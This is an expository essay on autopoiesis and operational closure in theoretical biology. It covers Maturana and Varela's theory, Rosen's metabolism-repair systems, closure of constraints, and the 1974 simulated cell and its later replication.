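# Autopoiesis and operational closure: self-production, viability and the claim that living is knowing

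## What autopoiesis means and where the idea came from

Autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "production", is a theory of what makes a living thing alive. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed it in Santiago in the early 1970s. They sought to explain life by how a system is organized, whereas others had looked for a special substance or a list of abilities such as growth and reproduction. On their account, a living system is a network of processes that makes the components those processes depend on, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings. The idea later spread to cognitive science, sociology and research on artificial life, often in a looser form that keeps the circularity but doesn't require the system to make its own components.

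A single cell shows the arrangement. Its enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, make fatty molecules called lipids. In water, these lipids gather into a thin double sheet, which closes around the cell as a membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together for the reactions to continue. If the membrane tears permanently, the enzymes drift away and lipid production stops. Without working enzymes, the membrane slowly falls apart because nothing repairs it. Enzymes wear out too, and the cell builds new ones with machinery that it also built. A cell can replace much of its matter this way and still be the same cell.

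### The definition of 1974

In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) gave the shortest form of the definition, which describes a network that produces components that meet two conditions.

The components must "participate recursively in the same network of productions" that produced them. "Recursively" means that the products in turn take part in production. For example, an enzyme helps to make lipids, the lipids help to hold the enzyme in place, and the same chemistry produces the enzyme's replacements. The alcohol that a yeast cell makes and releases does not meet this condition because it is waste, not a component.

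The components must also make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist. For molecules this is ordinary physical space, and it is mainly the membrane that separates a cell from its surroundings.

Each condition excludes things that the other would admit. In an autocatalytic chemical reaction, the products speed up their own production. The reaction feeds back into itself as the production condition requires, but in a flask, the glass holds it together. For this reason Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, denied that autocatalysis alone is autopoiesis. A crystal's own constituents form its edge, but they produce nothing, and their arrangement makes it a crystal. Varela, Maturana and Uribe applied this point to the simulated cell in their paper. If all its processes stopped at the same instant, its spatial relations would remain, but it would be a crystal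 and no longer an autopoietic unit.

Maturana and Varela called the opposite of autopoiesis allopoiesis, the production of something other than oneself. A car factory is allopoietic because it makes cars, while other firms make its walls and presses. A moving car is also allopoietic, because its running does not produce its pistons or tyres. The 1974 paper gives a subtler example, the ribosome, which is the particle in the cell that assembles proteins. Ribosomes make some of the proteins they consist of, but other processes in the cell put each ribosome together, so only the cell as a whole produces itself.

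The paper ends with a six-step test for deciding whether something is autopoietic. The last step allows components that the network does not produce to belong to it, provided that they are permanent and necessary participants in producing the others. The paper's own model depends on this exception. In the model, catalyst particles on a grid turn substrate into the links of a membrane, but nothing makes the catalyst. Maturana and Varela also held that a system either is autopoietic or is not, with no intermediate stage possible. This follows readily enough from a definition with no quantities in it, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks life began gradually.

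### Organisation, structure and disturbance

Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organisation from its structure. Its organisation is the set of relations among components that must hold for it to remain a system of its kind, and its structure is the actual components and relations that realise that organisation at a given moment. A bacterium and an amoeba share an organisation, although they differ in size, shape and most of their proteins, and so in structure. When a bacterium moves into the cold and alters the mix of lipids in its membrane, it changes its structure but keeps its organisation. If its structure changes so much that the loop of production can no longer run, the cell loses its organisation and dies.

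Maturana and Varela also described an autopoietic system as one that holds its own organisation constant, much as other machines hold a temperature or a pressure constant. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a thermostat can respond to a temperature that is slightly too high, while organisation in their sense is either present or absent, which leaves no small error to correct. By definition, the organisation stays the same for as long as the cell lives, so its constancy is not a discovery about cells. The founding texts hardly discuss the separate question of how a cell corrects a dangerous drift before it becomes fatal.

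Maturana held that what happens to a system at any moment depends on its structure at that moment, a principle he called structural determinism. Suppose the water around a bacterium becomes saltier. Water leaves the cell and the cell shrinks. If it has the right transport proteins, it takes up potassium, water returns and the cell recovers. A cell without those proteins stays shrunken and may die. The same change in salt has different effects because the cells differ. An outside event that triggers a change without determining what the change will be is called a perturbation. Maturana and Varela even wrote that autopoietic machines "do not have inputs or outputs".

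An experimenter can plot a cell's potassium uptake against salt concentration. Maturana and Varela did not deny this correlation, but they assigned it to the experimenter's description, which treats the cell as part of a larger arrangement. In their vocabulary, a brewer who measures the sugar going into yeast and the alcohol coming out is treating an autopoietic system as an allopoietic one. This approach works, but it doesn't explain how yeast produces itself.

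Structural determinism holds for anything with parts, so it cannot distinguish living things from nonliving ones. The structure of a window's glass, for example, determines how the window breaks.

Structural coupling is a history of mutual perturbation between a system and its medium in which the system's organisation survives. Bacteria living on milk sugar make the enzymes that digest it, and the acid they release changes the milk, which then perturbs them differently. After many rounds the cell's structure has followed the changes in its medium, and an onlooker sees a cell well suited to its surroundings. Maturana, in his introduction to the 1980 volume, wrote that this happens to any plastic system that keeps its organisation through repeated interactions. Living systems differ only in that the organisation they keep is the loop of self-production. Adaptation in this sense has no degrees,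 so a starving cell is as adapted as a thriving one until it disintegrates.

### The observer

"Anything said is said by an observer," wrote Maturana (1970) in *Biology of Cognition*. Someone looking down a microscope sees both the cell and its surroundings, and can therefore relate the two. The cell has no such view, only molecules that meet other molecules. Suppose that molecule A affects B, B then affects C, and as a result the cell makes less of D. A biologist who knows the whole sequence will say that A controls D. On Maturana's account, no control takes place among the molecules, which act only on their neighbours. He treats regulation, function, information and genetic coding in the same way, as useful descriptions by someone who can compare the part with the whole.

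Maturana illustrated the point about genes with two groups of builders, in a passage he and Varela reprinted. One group has a book that describes the house, and the workers know what they are building. The workers in the other group have identical books that describe only a process, a path of changing relationships to follow. They also build a house, but only an onlooker knows that it is one. Maturana thought the genome resembled the second kind of book.

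If every unit depends on someone distinguishing it, then a cell's boundary is partly the observer's doing. This is in tension with the theory's claim that an autopoietic system, unlike a car, produces its own boundary. Maturana replied that an act of distinction is a procedure that separates a unit from its background, and that an entity other than an observer can carry it out. The cell's chemistry performs such a procedure whenever it rebuilds the membrane. It is doubtful that "distinction" means the same thing in both uses, and readers who give more weight to the observer than to the membrane, or the reverse, come away with quite different theories.

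### Closed and open at once

A cell takes in sugar and gives off waste and heat, and it dies if this exchange stops. Closure in the theory refers instead to which processes produce which components. Each enzyme in a cell is produced by other parts of the same cell, even though its carbon atoms came from outside. The drawing of a cell at the front of the 1980 volume has some arrows of production that stay inside the boundary and others that cross it. According to the caption, the crossing arrows represent the system's "necessary material openness".

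Maturana and Varela deliberately left energy out of the definition. They argued that if the components can exist, the physical requirements have been met, and the organisation can be described without referring to those requirements. Later theorists of biological autonomy gave thermodynamics and the instability of living matter a much larger role. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos regard most of these additions as compatible with the original theory.

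### The problem and the founding texts

The theory began with a question from medical students. Maturana returned to the University of Chile in 1960, after six years of study and research abroad, and taught general biology. His students kept asking what living systems had possessed ever since their origin. He could list the usual features, such as reproduction, heredity, growth and irritability, but he could not tell whether the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was.

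Lists also have exceptions, such as the mule, which cannot reproduce but is plainly alive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* (2003), textbook lists also vary with their writers' interests. Randall Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, contrasts such lists of characteristics with the other usual answer, a list of material ingredients. In the 1974 paper, the logical objection to putting reproduction on any list is that a unit must exist before it can be reproduced. Evolution needs reproduction, so it comes later still. Etxeberria (2004), in *Autopoiesis and Natural Drift*, says the theory opposes the whole approach that centres life on genetic information, reproduction and evolution.

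The other aim was to explain living systems without appealing to purpose. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod had recently made "teleonomy", the apparent possession of a project, central to his account of life. Maturana and Varela replied that a purpose relates a machine to a wider context or a later state, and that these relations lie in the mind of whoever describes the machine. In their view, an early state of an embryo does not occur for the sake of the adult. They concluded that living systems "are purposeless systems". Varela later moved away from this position.

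Meanwhile, Maturana's work on colour vision had led him to treat the nervous system as a closed network. Letelier (2022), in *Cybernetics in Chile*, stresses Maturana's friendship with Heinz von Foerster, who directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. Maturana went there at von Foerster's invitation in 1968, spoke at a Chicago symposium on cognition in March 1969, and expanded the talk into *Biology of Cognition*, a 1970 laboratory report. The report already describes living systems as circular, and it contains the thesis that living is a process of cognition.

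Varela remarked that if circular organisation was enough to characterise living systems, it should be possible to state it more formally. Maturana wanted a full description in words first, and the two began to write one. They disliked the phrase "circular organisation", and Maturana found a replacement in 1971, or about 1972 according to *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (Whitaker, 2003). A friend, José Bulnes, had written an essay on Don Quixote's choice between the path of arms, *praxis*, and the path of letters, *poiesis*. Maturana used the second word to form "autopoiesis", which he valued because it had no history.

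Publishers and journals abroad rejected the English manuscript. Editorial Universitaria in Santiago published the work in Spanish as *De máquinas y seres vivos* ("On machines and living beings"). The 1980 English volume, which combined this book with the 1970 essay, dates the Spanish publication to 1972, while the 1974 paper gives 1973. That paper, written with Ricardo Uribe, appeared in the journal *BioSystems* and added the computer model. Varela recalled in Edge's *The Emergent Self* that he got the idea of cellular automata, grids of simple units that respond to their neighbours, from the mathematician John von Neumann.

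By then Maturana and Varela were going separate ways. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela extended the theory to systems that are closed but do not produce their own components. Evan Thompson, in an essay on *The Embodied Mind*, recalls that Varela finished *Principles* in Manhattan in 1978. Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo edited a new edition of *Principles* in 2025, with more than 220 marginal notes.

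### Kinds of evidence

Maturana and Varela's central claim was that autopoiesis is both necessary and sufficient for life. They said the only possible sign of success was the reader's agreement that all the phenomena of life depend on it. Later work draws on other kinds of support. Formal theory can show what follows from a definition and whether it is consistent, but not that any cell satisfies it. A simulation can show that simple rules are enough to produce a boundary that repairs itself. Varela (1997) called this kind of support "validation by construction" and distinguished it from the predictions on which physics mainly relied. But the programmer chooses the rules, so experiments are needed to show whether real chemistry behaves the same way. The 1974 paper proposed a then-untried experiment with a liposome (a small lipid bubble) whose membrane molecules form only at the concentrations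 found inside it. Descriptions of an immune system or a society as closed rest on interpreting a case, which is weak support unless the description leads to expectations that a rival description would not. Whether self-production amounts to knowing, or to having a purpose, depends partly on what those words mean, so experiments can refute a factual premise in such an argument but cannot settle it alone.

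## Definitions and mathematics of closure

A nervous system maintains itself as a distinct whole, but its activity does not produce neurons the way a cell's chemistry produces enzymes. Varela wanted a definition of closure that covered both. In *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) quote his definition from *Principles of Biological Autonomy*. The system's processes must form a network in which each must "recursively depend" on others for its "generation and realization". They must also make the system a recognisable unit in the domain where they exist.

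This definition closely follows the 1974 definition of autopoiesis but omits the components. Processes still depend on one another, but they need not do so by making molecules, so the definition can include the nervous system. However, it relies heavily on the terms "depend" and "generation" without specifying much about how processes depend on or generate one another. By 1997 Varela had moved away from this looser wording and was describing operational closure as a circular process "whose primary effect is its own production".

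Varela's closure thesis is that "every autonomous system is organizationally closed". In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) trace it to two papers he wrote on the way to the book, and to older ideas. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had described systems that are open to energy but closed to information and control, and Jean Piaget had argued that an open system needs some "cyclic closure" to exist as a system at all. How much the thesis claims depends on what "autonomous" means. If it just means "closed", the thesis is a definition and no case could count against it. If it means something that can be recognised separately, such as keeping an identity without outside control, the thesis is a conjecture that has to be checked against cases. Varela's phrase "we shall say that" suggests a definition.

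Varela used the term "organisational closure" in 1979, but he and Maturana later changed to "operational closure", the term used here. Some writers, including Vernon and colleagues, reserve "organisational closure" for operationally closed systems that also construct themselves.

### Enabling relations and an example with five processes

In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2014) replaced Varela's "depend" with a relation that an experimenter can test by interfering with one process and watching the others. The enactive approach, a programme Varela began with Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, explains mind through autonomy and active engagement with the world. Whenever stopping one process makes another stop, the first is an enabling condition for the second, and the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. For example, unplugging an air conditioner stops the regulation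 of a room's temperature, so the running of the machine is an enabling condition for that regulation. Turning the dial on the thermostat has only a contextual effect, because it changes the temperature at which the room settles but regulation continues.

A set of processes is operationally closed when every process in it has at least one arrow coming from another member and at least one arrow going to another member.

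Suppose the experimenter has found five processes. A enables B, B enables C, and C enables A. C also enables D, and E enables A.

| Process | Enabled by | Enables | In the closed network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C and E | B | Yes |
| B | A | C | Yes |
| C | B | A and D | Yes |
| D | C | None of the five | No |
| E | None of the five | A | No |

D fails because it has no outgoing arrow, and E fails because it has no incoming one. With both removed, A, B and C still each have an incoming and an outgoing arrow, since A enables B, B enables C, and C enables A. No smaller set works, because removing any of the three leaves nothing in the set to enable the next.

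E may still be indispensable to the network. Plants need sunlight to photosynthesise, but the sun does not depend on plants, so it stays outside their closed network. D could be the release of alcohol by yeast. The arrows do not represent interactions that only speed up or slow down a process.

Di Paolo and Thompson admit that the observer chooses which processes to study, but they insist that the loop, once found, does not depend on the observer. An experimenter who never recorded C would miss the loop. One who found more arrows might learn that the network was larger than A, B and C, but these three would still be closed. This seems right, but finding closure also depends on how finely the observer divides the processes. Somebody who treated A, B and C as a single process called "metabolism" would draw one circle with an arrow in from E and an arrow out to D, and would find no closure.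 Di Paolo and Thompson speak of observing "at the right level", but the definition gives no rule for finding that level.

The condition is also mathematically rather weak. If one arrow runs from a process in one loop to a process in a second, otherwise separate loop, every process still has an arrow in and an arrow out. The whole therefore passes as one closed network, although the first loop gets nothing from the second. A, B and C would also pass a stricter test, which requires a path along the arrows from every process to every other.

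### Precariousness

A system can be operationally closed without being autonomous. Di Paolo and Thompson give the example of a cellular automaton that has settled into equilibrium. Each square of the grid keeps its state because its neighbours keep theirs, so the squares form a closed but trivial network. (Beer finds a more interesting kind of closure in the glider, a pattern that travels across such a grid.) Di Paolo and Thompson therefore define an autonomous system as one that is both operationally closed and precarious, meaning that each process in it would stop or run down without the support of the network.

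A process is precarious if it would stop without the network it belongs to. This does not follow from its being enabled by another process in the network, because an enabling relation holds only in given circumstances, and removing the whole network changes them. Suppose that C enables A, and that B gives off a waste product which blocks an outside source that could also keep A running. As long as B runs, stopping C stops A, so an experimenter would record that C enables A. When the whole network is removed, the waste clears, the outside source takes over and A continues, so A is not precarious. The membrane of a cell is precarious, since no outside source supplies repair materials when metabolism fails.

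On this view, each part of a living thing always tends towards stopping, and the other parts keep it going. Di Paolo and Thompson argue that precariousness is the lack of any property that would keep a process going alone, so a computer model can approximate it but never capture it. A programmer can set a rate of decay, but in an organism whatever sets that rate is itself liable to decay. This describes programs fairly, since their parameters persist because the machine maintains them. But Di Paolo and Thompson themselves say that a model of a river is not a river either, so it is less clear that the limit is specific to models of living things.

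Precariousness excludes the idle grid but not a candle flame. Heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning supplies the heat. If any one of these processes stops, the others stop too, and no outside source replaces it. The wax and wick correspond to E, and the light on the wall to D. The flame therefore meets both conditions. Defenders can accept this and say that living things also have adaptivity, the capacity to regulate themselves according to whether they are heading towards breakdown or away from it, which a flame seems to lack. But then autonomy no longer separates living bodies from everything else.

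### Rosen's metabolism-repair systems

Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, had arrived at a similar circle by 1958, before Maturana and Varela and from a different direction. *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems* (Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis, 2003) introduces his metabolism-repair systems with the breakdown of sugar. The enzyme hexokinase turns glucose into glucose phosphate, and a second enzyme turns that into fructose phosphate. Both enzymes wear out, so the cell needs something to replace each of them. Those replacers also wear out and need replacers of their own, which leads to an endless regress. Rosen avoided the regress by having the metabolism itself renew the replacers.

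In his later version, he treated the whole metabolism as one mathematical map. A and B now stand for sets of materials instead of processes.

1. **Metabolism.** The map f takes raw materials a from the set A and turns them into products b in the set B, so that f(a) = b.
2. **Repair.** Many other maps from A to B are conceivable. The repair map Φ (phi) takes the products b and picks out, from all the permitted metabolisms, the one that is to run: Φ(b) = f.
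3. **Replication.** Something must supply Φ. The map β (beta) obtains it from the metabolism: β(f) = Φ. In spite of the name, this has nothing to do with having offspring.
4. **Closing the loop.** If β needed yet another map to produce it, the regress would start again. Rosen therefore identified β with something the system already contains, an element of B.

The last step is strange because b is a product and β is a map. The step works if no two permitted repair maps give the same metabolism when applied to b. Then b and f together determine Φ, so b can fill the role of β. Letelier and colleagues call the proof delicate because this condition is seldom met.

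Arithmetic with remainders gives a small example of closure. The example uses only the numbers 0 to 4 and keeps the remainder on division by 5 after every multiplication. Each permitted metabolism multiplies by a fixed number, and the metabolism f multiplies by 2. The raw material 4 then gives 8, which leaves 3, so the product b is 3. Each permitted repair map multiplies the product by a fixed number m and uses the result as the multiplier for the new metabolism. For the product 3, m = 4 gives back f, because 3 times 4 is 12, which leaves 2. No other m works, so the product and the metabolism together determine the repair map. If every rule for going from products to metabolisms were permitted, 625 of them would give f for the product 3 while differing elsewhere, and the loop would not close. Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure*,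 gave the first mathematical example of a system of Rosen's kind in which the repair map is uniquely determined in this way.

Rosen stated the result in Aristotle's terms. The material cause of glucose phosphate is the glucose it came from, and its efficient cause is hexokinase, which converts the glucose. An organism may take in materials from outside, but it must produce all of its efficient causes internally. Rosen's central claim was that all organisms, and no other material systems, are "closed to efficient causation".

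Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis argue that every autopoietic system is a metabolism-repair system, but not every metabolism-repair system is autopoietic. In an autopoietic network, the products of some processes bring about the others, so all the efficient causes come from within the network. Rosen's equations, however, do not require a boundary, so a mathematical object such as the remainders can satisfy them without separating itself from anything. They add that the two classes may coincide among systems made of molecules. The argument is persuasive as a comparison but is not a proof, because it relies on a verbal translation that counts "the configuration of the network" as an efficient cause, and Maturana and Varela never stated their theory in a form that would let anyone check this.

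### Can an algorithm capture closure?

Rosen also concluded that no Turing machine, the idealised computer that defines what an algorithm can do, could simulate a metabolism-repair system. Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis extended this to living cells by arguing that autopoietic systems belong to Rosen's class and so are not computable either. This inference is valid only if nothing in the class is computable, but the example with remainders satisfies all of Rosen's equations and can be run on a pocket calculator. A defender may object, correctly, that numbers do not make anything, so the example has no real efficient causes. But then the computer fails to reproduce the physical making, not the closed form of the equations, and no simulation of anything makes the thing it simulates.

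Two published models also suggest that Rosen's closure is computable. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, wrote it in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that can express exactly what a Turing machine can compute. Rosen's loop amounts to an equation with the same unknown function on both sides. Such an equation always has a solution in the lambda calculus, because any expression can act on any other, including itself. Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, built the system in a language for simulating biochemical reactions. It reached stable states under some starting conditions, but they did not claim that this formally proved computability.

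Rubin and colleagues renewed Rosen's claim in August 2026. They object that one computable reconstruction uses equations that misstate Rosen's scheme and relies on a notion of computation that allows a computation to run forever. They argue that the model fails if every computation must finish. They also cite Turing's proof that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. In their view, confirming that a system had achieved closure would require a supervisor to check that all its loops close without hanging, and this is the same undecidable question.

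The objection about the equations is a matter for specialists in Rosen's work, and A. H. Louie has raised similar complaints about other attempted refutations. The rest of the argument is weak. Rubin and colleagues conclude that biological closure is a process that does not halt, but that does not make it uncomputable. A program that prints the digits of pi never finishes, yet pi is computable because the program produces each digit in finite time. Turing's theorem shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. It does not rule out methods for particular systems. For any finite diagram of enabling relations, one can remove every process that lacks either an incoming or an outgoing arrow and repeat until no more can be removed, a procedure that always ends. To make their case, Rubin and colleagues would need to show that a general test for closure could be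 used to solve the halting problem, but they show only that the two problems are similar.

Their biological example does not help much. They follow Rosen in taking protein folding as the model case, arguing that cells need folded enzymes and that enzymes cannot fold their active sites outside the organisation of a cell. Many proteins do need helpers to fold, but in the experiments for which Christian Anfinsen shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, unfolded ribonuclease, an enzyme, refolded in a test tube and recovered its activity with no cell present.

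Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions provisional and grant that computers can simulate living things in specific respects. They also distinguish three claims that are conflated under the term "non-computable". The first is that no algorithm can generate a system's behaviour, and the second is that no finite set of axioms can describe it completely. The third, which they attribute to Maturana, Varela and the enactive approach, is that computation does not explain meaning or autonomy even where it predicts behaviour. This third claim could be true of a computable system, so the argument about halting does not support it.

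*A Tale of Two Principles* (Guénin--Carlut, 2026) takes up a more defensible idea from Rosen's work. Any model of a system includes some variables and leaves out the rest on the assumption that they do not matter. The usual law for a pendulum holds until friction frays the string, and then facts about the string that the model left out begin to matter. Organisms keep changing which facts matter, so a model with a fixed list of variables is unlikely to work for an organism's whole life. This is a good reason to expect to revise one's models, but it does not imply that the revised models would be uncomputable.

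### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, thought that Rosen was on the right track but gave biologists no way to tell which things in a cell are the efficient causes. They had a similar complaint about autopoiesis, that everyone agreed cells are open to matter and energy and closed in their organisation, but nobody had said exactly what closes. They proposed that the constraints close, meaning the relatively stable parts that channel the flow of matter and energy.

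An object C is a constraint on a process in which A becomes B, at a given timescale, if C makes a difference to how the process runs and the features of C that make the difference remain unchanged through the process at that timescale. For example, an enzyme makes a reaction that might otherwise take centuries happen almost at once, and it is back in its original form at the end. The timescale matters because the enzyme changes briefly while it is bound to the molecule it is working on, and it breaks down over hours or days. It counts as unchanged only over the length of the whole reaction. The molecule being converted is not a constraint, because the reaction uses it up.

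Many nonliving things are constraints. An inclined plane guides a rolling ball, but the rolling does not maintain the plane. Closure requires dependence between constraints. One constraint depends on a second when the second constrains a process that produces or repairs the features the first needs. For example, ribosomes assemble an enzyme by reading a strand of messenger RNA, which they do not consume. The ribosomes and the RNA both constrain that assembly, so the enzyme depends on both.

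A set of constraints is closed when every member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. Montévil and Mossio add two refinements. First, each member must depend directly on another, with no later process between the supporting constraint and the feature it maintains. Second, the set must not split into two closed sets, which rules out the two loops joined by a single arrow. In their example, a chain of five constraints, the middle three form a closed set. The constraint at one end supports another but depends on none, like E in the earlier example, and the constraint at the other end depends on another but supports none, like D.

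The enzyme and the membrane are the smallest biological example of closure. Suppose the enzyme catalyses the last step in making a membrane lipid, and that the lipid's insertion into the membrane counts as part of the same process. The enzyme is then a constraint on a process that repairs the membrane, so the membrane depends on the enzyme. The membrane is a constraint on diffusion, because it changes where molecules can drift and their drifting leaves it intact. This keeps the enzymes concentrated, and their effect depends partly on their concentration, so the enzymes also depend on the membrane and the pair is closed. A real cell needs many more constraints, including the ribosomes that replace the enzymes.

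An enzyme acts in a fraction of a second, while a membrane must last far longer. The membrane therefore depends on something faster than itself, and the enzyme on something slower. Montévil and Mossio hold that every closed set must contain both kinds of dependence. In a simple loop, if we subtract from each constraint's timescale the timescale of the constraint that supports it, the differences sum to zero. Some must therefore be positive and others negative, unless all the timescales are equal.

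This account better answers the objection that closure is too easy to satisfy. The water cycle does not qualify, although each of its steps, from evaporation to clouds, rain, rivers and the sea, eventually depends on the others. The cloud turns into the rain and the rain into the river, so each is used up in making the next and none is a constraint on the others. The sun and the shape of the ground drive and channel the water from outside the cycle. A river does cut the bed that guides it, so the bed is one constraint that depends on the flow it channels. Closure would require another constraint that both supports the riverbed and depends on it.

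A flame is harder to classify. Its hot zone persists while gas streams through it and controls how the vapour burns, so it is a constraint, and the burning maintains it. The hot zone alone does not meet the definition of closure, which requires at least two constraints. But its heat also drives a rising draught, which pulls in the fresh air that keeps the zone hot. If the hot zone and the draught count as two constraints, the flame appears closed. One could object that they act at much the same speed and so lack the required mixture of fast and slow, but that is a weak reason to deny closure to a candle flame while granting it to a bacterium. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, judge closure outside biology to be "highly unlikely". They also concede that simpler forms of self-determination in self-organising physical systems, which include flames,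 remain controversial.

Garson objected in 2017 that theories of this type apply to too many things. Rider, in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that Garson mistakes their purpose. Rider reads closure of constraints as a deliberately simplified guide to building models, and an abstract model will naturally fit some things it was not built for. This is a reasonable defence of the theory's usefulness in the laboratory, but it gives up on using closure alone to determine what is alive. Montévil and Mossio had never claimed that closure could do this. They hold that every organism realises closure and leave open whether everything that realises closure is an organism.

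Nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any cell, so Montévil and Mossio advise ascribing closure only to the largest closed set in the best description available. This rule matters when closure is used to decide where one individual ends and another begins.

### Categories and fixed points

Hirota, Saigo and Taguchi (2023), in *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory*, took a more abstract approach. They worried that diagrams with circles and arrows lead readers to treat processes as things. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes structures mainly through arrows between objects. If one arrow ends at the object where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow. Each object also has an identity arrow, which leads back to the same object and leaves any arrow it combines with unchanged. A category with only one object is a monoid.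 All its arrows begin and end at that object, so any two of them combine into an arrow that also belongs to the monoid.

Their version has a single object, the self, and each arrow is a way the self depends on itself through something else. For example, a bacterium swims to a richer patch of water, and the patch keeps it alive, so an arrow runs from the bacterium through its environment and back. To recover the separate processes of the usual diagram, they build a second category whose objects are the arrows of the first. The identity arrow of the first category becomes an object with exactly one arrow to every object in the second. They compare it to a cell's membrane, which is one of the cell's processes but enables a great many of the others.

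The mathematics behind this attractive comparison is very permissive. The whole numbers under addition form a monoid, and Hirota and colleagues concede that anything with a recursive property can be described as one. They look to precariousness to narrow down what qualifies, and leave the formal work for later. Their wording of precariousness is also stronger than Di Paolo and Thompson's original, because they say the entire system ceases to exist if any one enabling relation disappears. A cell with two pumps for the same ion can lose one and survive, so it would fail their version but meet the original. Arrows in a category must also combine, so if A enables B and B enables C, then A must enable C. That is false when removing A lets a substitute for B take over.

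Closure can also be written as a fixed point, something that an operation returns unchanged. Varela worked along similar lines with self-referring expressions such as "x = not x", which has no solution if x must be true or false. He gave these expressions a value of their own, which he called the autonomous state. Kauffman (2017), in *Mathematical Work of Francisco Varela*, says that Varela took such states as axioms, but that one can construct them in a space whose members also act as functions on that space.

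*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (Sarti and Citti, October 2026) gives the most developed fixed-point version of closure. It describes a cell by a field φ, which can be read as the concentration of a chemical at each point of a surface. The inside of the cell is where φ is above a threshold, the outside is where φ is below it, and the boundary is the line where φ equals it. One equation governs the inside and another the outside. The operation 𝒜 takes a field, solves both equations together with the boundary, and returns a field. Closure is the condition 𝒜(φ) = φ. When it holds, the boundary is also unchanged, because φ defines the boundary.

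They use a standard theorem to argue that a fixed point exists, and they do not expect it to be the only one. This matters more than they allow, because in their example reaction a dish with uniform contents and no cell is also a steady state, so the existence of a fixed point does not guarantee a cell. It also does not show that a cell would recover from a disturbance, which is a separate question about stability. For the case they care about most, with different equations inside and outside the cell, they have no proof that the condition can be met and rely on simulations in which spots hold their shape and divide.

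Sarti and Citti mainly address a different limit. A fixed point by definition stays the same, but living things have histories in which the rules themselves change. They therefore add a second, slower time along which the equations can vary, so that the cell passes through a series of closures. In their simulations, round spots become square or hexagonal after such a change, and their descendants inherit the new shape. But the programmers choose the new equations and when they take effect, so the model cell produces its own boundary but not the laws that govern it.

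## Computer simulations of self-producing cells

Programmers also chose the laws in the oldest model of a self-producing cell. Varela, Maturana and Uribe published this model together with their definition of autopoiesis. In *Autopoiesis* they called it a "minimal case satisfying the conditions for autopoietic organization". If they were right, a few dozen particles on a grid can have the organisation of a living cell.

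### The 1974 model

Each square of the grid is empty or holds one particle, which is a substrate (S), a catalyst (K) or a link (L). At every time step, the program moves particles at random to neighbouring squares and applies three reactions wherever the right particles meet.

1. **Production: K + 2S → K + L.** Two substrates next to the catalyst turn into one link, and the catalyst stays as it was.
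2. **Bonding.** Neighbouring links join. A link can have at most two bonds, so links form chains and never branch. The program also forbids sharp angles between bonds.
3. **Decay: L → 2S.** Any link may turn back into two substrates at any time, and it then loses its bonds.

Bonded links do not move. Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but the catalyst and free links cannot.

When a chain happens to close around the catalyst, substrate can still enter, but the links that the catalyst makes from it cannot leave, so they accumulate inside. Eventually a link in the chain decays and leaves a gap. With so many free links inside, there is a good chance that one will drift into the gap and bond with the loose ends, closing the chain again. Repair can fail, because the catalyst may drift out through the gap first. But over a long run new links can replace much of the membrane, although the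 program contains no instruction to repair anything.

### The missing rule

In the 1990s Barry McMullin, an engineer in Dublin, set out to rebuild the model. He compared the published algorithm with the published results and found significant discrepancies (McMullin 1997). Varela gave him permission to print some old documentation and source code in Fortran IV. By reading the code alongside the results, McMullin recovered an interaction that every earlier description of the model had left out.

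McMullin and Varela (1997) found that the simulated cells depended on a rule they named chain-based bond inhibition. Under this rule, a free link cannot form a bond while it is next to a link that already has two bonds. Without it, the free links inside a cell tend to bond with one another, and because bonded links do not move, they cannot reach a break in the membrane to repair it. The rule keeps links near the membrane free. They can still repair a gap because the links on either side of it have each lost a bond.

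McMullin and Varela used a new program, SCL (for substrate, catalyst and link). In a companion report, McMullin (1997) explained that it kept the general chemistry of the original program but not its algorithm. Cells still formed spontaneously and persisted. This is better evidence than a rerun of the original would have been, because it shows that the result did not depend on the quirks of one program.

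The claim as printed in 1974 was still wrong, since the published rules did not produce lasting cells. The most likely explanation is that the write-up left out the rule, since it was in the code of an early version. But needing this rule also weakens the model as an argument about chemistry, because repair depends on both the three simple reactions and a rule that keeps the repair material usable.

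In *Towards Autopoietic Computing*, Briscoe and Dini (2010) went much further, concluding that the closure in the original simulation was an artefact of its coding and that the published version failed because autopoietic systems are non-computable, as Letelier and colleagues had argued. This seems backwards, because the missing rule is an ordinary instruction to check the neighbouring squares, and the cells repair themselves once the program includes it. Someone who thinks that no algorithm can capture autopoiesis has to explain why the corrected model is not autopoietic, and the failed replication does not help explain that.

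### The six-step test

The 1974 paper gives six questions for testing whether a system is autopoietic. Von Kamp applied them to the model in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* (2002), a doctoral thesis that McMullin supervised.

| Question | The 1974 cell |
|---|---|
| Does the unit have an identifiable boundary? | Yes, while the chain is closed |
| Does it consist of distinct components? | Yes, the links and the catalyst |
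| Do the components' properties determine how they interact and change? | Yes, through the rules |
| Do the boundary's components form it by their own interactions? | Yes, by bonding, while the chain is closed |
| Do the components' interactions produce the boundary's components? | Yes, the catalyst makes links from substrate |
| Do they produce all the other components too? | No, nothing produces the catalyst |

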